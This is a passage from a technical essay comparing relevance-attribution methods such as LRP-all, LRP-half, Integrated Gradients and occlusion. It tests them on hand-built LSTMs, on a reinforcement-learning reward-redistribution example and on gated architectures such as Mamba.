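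LRP-all does worse on the automaton-based network. In that network, only the latest letter supplies content, and earlier letters act through the input gates. LRP-all therefore assigns all the relevance to the last letter of the string, whatever it is. In "abaaa", the first two letters determine the answer, and the last a could be any other letter without changing the score, so an explanation that credits only that a is wrong.

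Occlusion also highlights irrelevant letters in this network, for a different reason. Setting a letter to zero leaves every cell empty, which the network treats as the start of a new string. Zeroing the c in "acb" therefore also erases the a, so occlusion assigns relevance to the c.

LRP-all clearly succeeds only on the bracket network. When a closing bracket arrives, the network computes the new top of the stack from a weighted sum of the remaining items, with each item weighted twice as much as the one before. If a round bracket and then a square one remain, the sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the negative sign means a square bracket is on top. The epsilon rule divides a relevance of 1 in proportion to these terms, giving −1 to the round bracket and 2 to the square one. The last unclosed bracket has the largest relevance, as Hao expected.

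No other method did reasonably well on this network, and the three gradient-based ones returned only zeros. The network multiplies the sum by a large constant before applying a tanh, so the slope of the tanh is practically zero. LRP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, and that ratio does not vanish. This advantage over Gradient × Input did not appear in the arithmetic tasks because both methods passed them.

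On the counting network, the epsilon rule makes the explanation depend on the order of the letters, which the network ignores. For "aabbb", the score for "true" is −0.43. The cell state is exactly 0 after "aabb", so the last b accounts for the entire final state and receives all −0.43, while the first four letters receive nothing. "bbbaa" ends with the same state and score, but its state never passes through zero, and LRP-all gives −0.43 to each b and 0.43 to each a.

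Hao tested whether less extreme gates would fix this. He lowered the value that holds the gates open from 50 to values between 4 and 12, which makes the cell leak slightly, so its state after a tie is no longer exactly zero. He then generated explanations for 1,000 random strings that each contained a tie. The table shows how often the letters up to the tie received no relevance.

| Gate value before the sigmoid | Average state at a tie | Accuracy | Blank up to the tie |
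|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.0087 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 7 | −0.00049 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| 9 | −0.000067 | 100.0% | 69.9% |
| 12 | −0.0000033 | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The stabiliser of 0.001 probably contributes to these blanks. With a state of 0.0005 and no stabiliser, the old state would receive a tiny relevance, and the next division would enlarge it again, so every letter would get the right amount. The stabiliser triples the denominator of that division, so two thirds of the relevance disappears.

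### A deletion test without broken sentences

Hao's deletion test removes the letter with the highest relevance, recomputes the explanation, and repeats until none of the four pairs is left. Any string of letters is a valid input, so the test avoids the objection that deletion produces ungrammatical sentences. The table gives the average percentage of the string that had to be deleted, over 100 random strings, where lower is better.

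| Explanation | Counter-based | Automaton-based |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP-all | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random deletion | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |

On the counter-based network, LRP-all does far better than random deletion and about as well as occlusion, although it misses half of each pair. Deleting the b from "acb" destroys the pair, just as deleting the a does. An explanation can therefore score fairly well on a deletion test while omitting necessary evidence, and LRP-all may do so on the film reviews despite its score of 97.

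On the automaton-based network, LRP-all removes letters one by one from the end of the string. Random strings usually contain a pair near the beginning, so it has to remove almost all of the letters.

### Are the expected heatmaps the only correct ones?

Some of Hao's expectations depend on what an explanation is supposed to measure. In "aacb", he counts both a's as relevant. Occlusion gives them practically no relevance on the counter-based network, because either a is enough to open the gate. That result is correct if relevance means the effect of removing one a.

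The subsequence task also does not determine how a and b should share the relevance. For "acb", LRP-all gives all the relevance to the b, and Integrated Gradients gives almost all of it to the a. Both conserve the score, but only Integrated Gradients meets Hao's standard, because its 0.04 for the b is not zero. His standard concerns where the relevance falls, so it is closer to the tests with known positions than to the fidelity test.

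The explanation also depends on the target class. When Hao explained "false" on the counting network, every method returned zeros. This is correct, because the score for "false" is the same for every input. Explaining the difference between the two scores would have been more informative.

These objections do not justify LRP-all's results on the subsequence networks. If relevance is meant to show which letters the answer depends on, no reasonable definition assigns none of it to the a in "acb" and all of it to the last a in "abaaa". LRP-all does trace where the content of the active cell came from, but that would mislead someone who wants to know why the network answered "true".

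One of Hao's criticisms of Integrated Gradients probably rests on an error from approximating the method's integral with too few steps. He found that its explanations of "accb" differed between three versions of the counter-based network that behave almost identically. The versions multiply each letter by 8, 16 or 64 before a tanh, which returns nearly 1 in every case. The exact integral depends on the multiplier only through this tanh, so it should be nearly the same for all three. But with a multiplier of 64, almost all the change happens in the first few hundredths of the path, and evenly spaced steps can miss it.

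### Do hand-set weights resemble trained ones?

The numerical failure on the counting network depends heavily on Hao's choice of weights. His standard networks use a gate value of 50, although 7 is enough for perfect accuracy. The state also returns to exactly zero only because every letter adds or subtracts the same amount. In an LSTM that reads word embeddings, hundreds of words add different amounts, which are unlikely to cancel exactly.

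It is harder to judge whether trained LSTMs work like the subsequence networks. Hao cites Weiss and colleagues, who found that LSTMs naturally learn to use cell states as counters, and this supports the counter-based design. He gives no comparable evidence that training produces an automaton whose forget gates are always shut, a design in which all information from earlier inputs has to pass through a gate. LRP-all's worst result may therefore come from the least realistic network.

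Hao concludes that users of a trained LSTM do not know what kind of computation it performs, so they cannot tell whether an explanation method suits it. The concern would be much more concrete if someone found a trained network that uses its gates as the counter-based network does.

### Explanations as rewards

Arras and colleagues report such a network in the 2019 chapter. It comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent often receives its reward only at the end of an episode and must work out which of its actions led to it. Estimating the value of an early action normally means averaging over all possible continuations of the episode, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the delay.

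RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, redistributes rewards after an episode is complete. An LSTM learns to predict the total reward from the sequence of states and actions, and an explanation method such as LRP then divides the prediction among the steps. The relevance of each step becomes its new reward. The new rewards leave the best policies unchanged, and in the ideal case none of them is delayed, so the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. A wrong explanation therefore changes the rewards the agent learns from, as well as misleading a reader.

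In the chapter's example, an agent moves left or right along a line with coins and a moneybag. Only coins collected after the moneybag count, and the agent gets the reward for them at the end. At each step, the LSTM receives four binary features as input: whether the agent has collected the moneybag, whether it has collected a coin, and which of the two moves it made.

### An LSTM redesigned for LRP

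This experiment uses one of the reduced LSTMs that Arras and colleagues designed to make relevance easier to trace. The table gives the purpose of each change.

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No forget gate | Early content keeps its full size, and later inputs cannot erase it |
| No output gate | The cell cannot hide content and reveal it later |
| Positive cell input with a negative bias | Additions cannot cancel each other, and the bias keeps the memory from filling up merely because time passes |
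| Cell input depends only on the current input | The relevance of an addition does not leak to earlier steps |
| Input gate depends only on earlier cell outputs | The current input reaches the cell only as a signal |

The forget and output gates also break what the chapter calls the Markov property, because they let a later input change what an earlier one contributed. Without these gates, the amount a step adds to the memory is final. The cell starts empty and its output function then returns zero, so the network passes nothing on until something has entered the cell.

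The redesign simplifies the flow of relevance, but it also forces conditions such as "only after the moneybag" into the input gate, to which LRP-all assigns no relevance. Each addition to a cell is now the product of an input gate, which depends only on the past, and a cell input, which depends only on the present. An earlier event can therefore change how much a later coin adds only through the input gate. In a standard LSTM, some of that influence could also pass through the cell input, which receives the previous cell output.

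### The missing moneybag

According to Arras and colleagues, the trained LSTM stores the moneybag in its memory and uses that information to open the input gate of a cell that counts coins. LRP-all assigned relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. LRP-prop and LRP-half also assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. In a second episode, where the agent collected coins without the moneybag, the coins received no relevance, which is correct because they earned nothing.

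Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent takes the moneybag and then two coins, for a total reward of 2, and that the gate's bias absorbs no relevance. LRP-all gives each coin 1 and the moneybag 0. LRP-half gives each coin 0.5 and sends the other 0.5 through the gate to the moneybag, which receives 1 in total.

If agents with the moneybag always go on to collect two coins, the ideal redistribution would assign the full reward of 2 to taking the moneybag, because any smaller amount would leave expected reward for later. LRP-half is closer to this than LRP-all but still assigns half of the reward late, so it detects the event but gives it too little reward.

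LRP-half and LRP-prop also lost a little relevance. Arras and colleagues trace this mainly to the input gate at the first step. There is no earlier cell output then, so the gate's bias absorbs any relevance the gate receives.

The network's design helps explain why LRP-half and LRP-prop work here after failing on the film reviews. The network has no forget gate, so LRP-half does not halve the relevance of stored content at every step. The gate and signal are now both positive, so their sum is close to zero only when both are tiny, and LRP-prop no longer produces huge relevances of opposite sign.

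The evidence is thin because the chapter shows only one episode with a rewarded moneybag and one without, and gives no average over many episodes. Arras and colleagues also state that they did not evaluate how well an agent learns from the redistributed rewards. But one clear case proves that training can produce an LSTM in which LRP-all misses a necessary event. How often this happens in standard LSTMs has not been measured.

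### The equal split in newer networks

The moneybag result suggests giving gates some relevance. The obvious way to do so is to split relevance equally between the gate and the signal, but this rule, LRP-half, failed badly on standard LSTMs. The same split has nevertheless become common in newer architectures. *MambaLRP*, for example, derives it for the gate in each Mamba block.

The derivation starts from Gradient × Input. Let $z_A$ be the output of the recurrent component and $z_B$ the gate, so that the block computes $y = z_A \cdot z_B$. Both depend on the same input $x$. Other steps of the method have already made each of them behave like a linear function of $x$ without a constant, so that $\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x} x = z_A$ and likewise for $z_B$. If a prime marks the derivative with respect to $x$, differentiating the product and multiplying by $x$ gives

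$$x\,y' = (x\,z_A')\,z_B + z_A\,(x\,z_B') = 2\,z_A z_B = 2y$$

Gradient × Input gives $x$ twice the relevance of $y$. For example, if $z_A = 2x$ and $z_B = 3x$, then at $x = 1$ the product $z_A z_B$ is 6 and its derivative is 12. Gradient × Input therefore returns 12. To restore conservation, *MambaLRP* treats half of the product as a constant, which halves the gradient and gives each factor half of the relevance.

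Conservation alone would not require the equal split, since holding the gate constant, as LRP-all does, would also remove the doubling. *MambaLRP* adopts the equal split because it keeps the direction of the gradient. The paper then compares the options with a deletion score, where higher is better. The table shows the results for a small Mamba model on film reviews and for a version of Mamba that classifies images.

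| Treatment | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split at the block's gate | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Doubling left uncorrected | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant, as in LRP-all | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Equal split, but recurrent component uncorrected | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Holding the gate constant conserves relevance but scores lower than leaving the doubling in place. In these models, the ranking seems to depend more on letting the gate's branch carry relevance than on conserving relevance at that product. Leaving out the correction in the last row, which treats the recurrent component much as LRP-all treats gates, lowers the score most.

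*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the equal split in language models to estimate how important internal components are. The exact method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient, and RelP replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In the test sentences, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For one type of layer in Qwen2-0.5B, the correlation with activation patching was 0.717 for attribution patching and 0.981 for RelP.

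This is weak support for the equal split. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed several rules at once and did not test the equal split on its own. They applied it only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, because the others contain no such gates. But the largest gain came in GPT-2 Large, which has no such gates, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

### Does the type of gate explain the difference?

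The gate function may explain why LRP-half fails on LSTMs and succeeds in Mamba. This is an inference from the theory behind LRP-all, and neither *MambaLRP* nor *RelP* proposes it. The theory relies on the sigmoid never reaching zero, so the product of gate and signal has a root only where the signal is zero. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, which is zero at $x = 0$. The product therefore also has a root where the gate's input is zero, and the argument for assigning all the relevance to the signal no longer holds.

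Integrated Gradients gives an idea of how much this could matter. If a signal rises from 0 to 1 while a gate's value before its activation function rises with it from 0 to 2, the method assigns 19% of the product to a sigmoid gate, which starts at 0.5, and 56% to a SiLU gate, which starts at 0. An equal split is therefore a fair approximation for the SiLU gate but a poor one for the sigmoid gate.

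But the type of gate cannot be the whole explanation. Attention in Transformers multiplies each value by a softmax weight, which, like the output of a sigmoid, is never exactly zero. By the argument above, the value should receive all the relevance. Yet AttnLRP successfully splits the relevance equally between the value and the weight, using a rule that *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) sets out. Mamba's recurrent component is an exception in the other direction. Some of its coefficients are linear functions of the input and can be zero, but *MambaLRP* holds them constant with good results.

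The moneybag network has a sigmoid input gate but no forget gate, and LRP-half still found the moneybag. This suggests that LRP-half probably did poorly on the arithmetic tasks because of repeated halving at the forget gate instead.

An experiment on the film-review LSTM could distinguish between the two explanations by using LRP-all at the forget gates and the equal split at the input gates. If repeated halving is the main problem, this mixture should select words much better than LRP-half did. If it still did no better than chance, the sigmoid gates would be the more likely cause.
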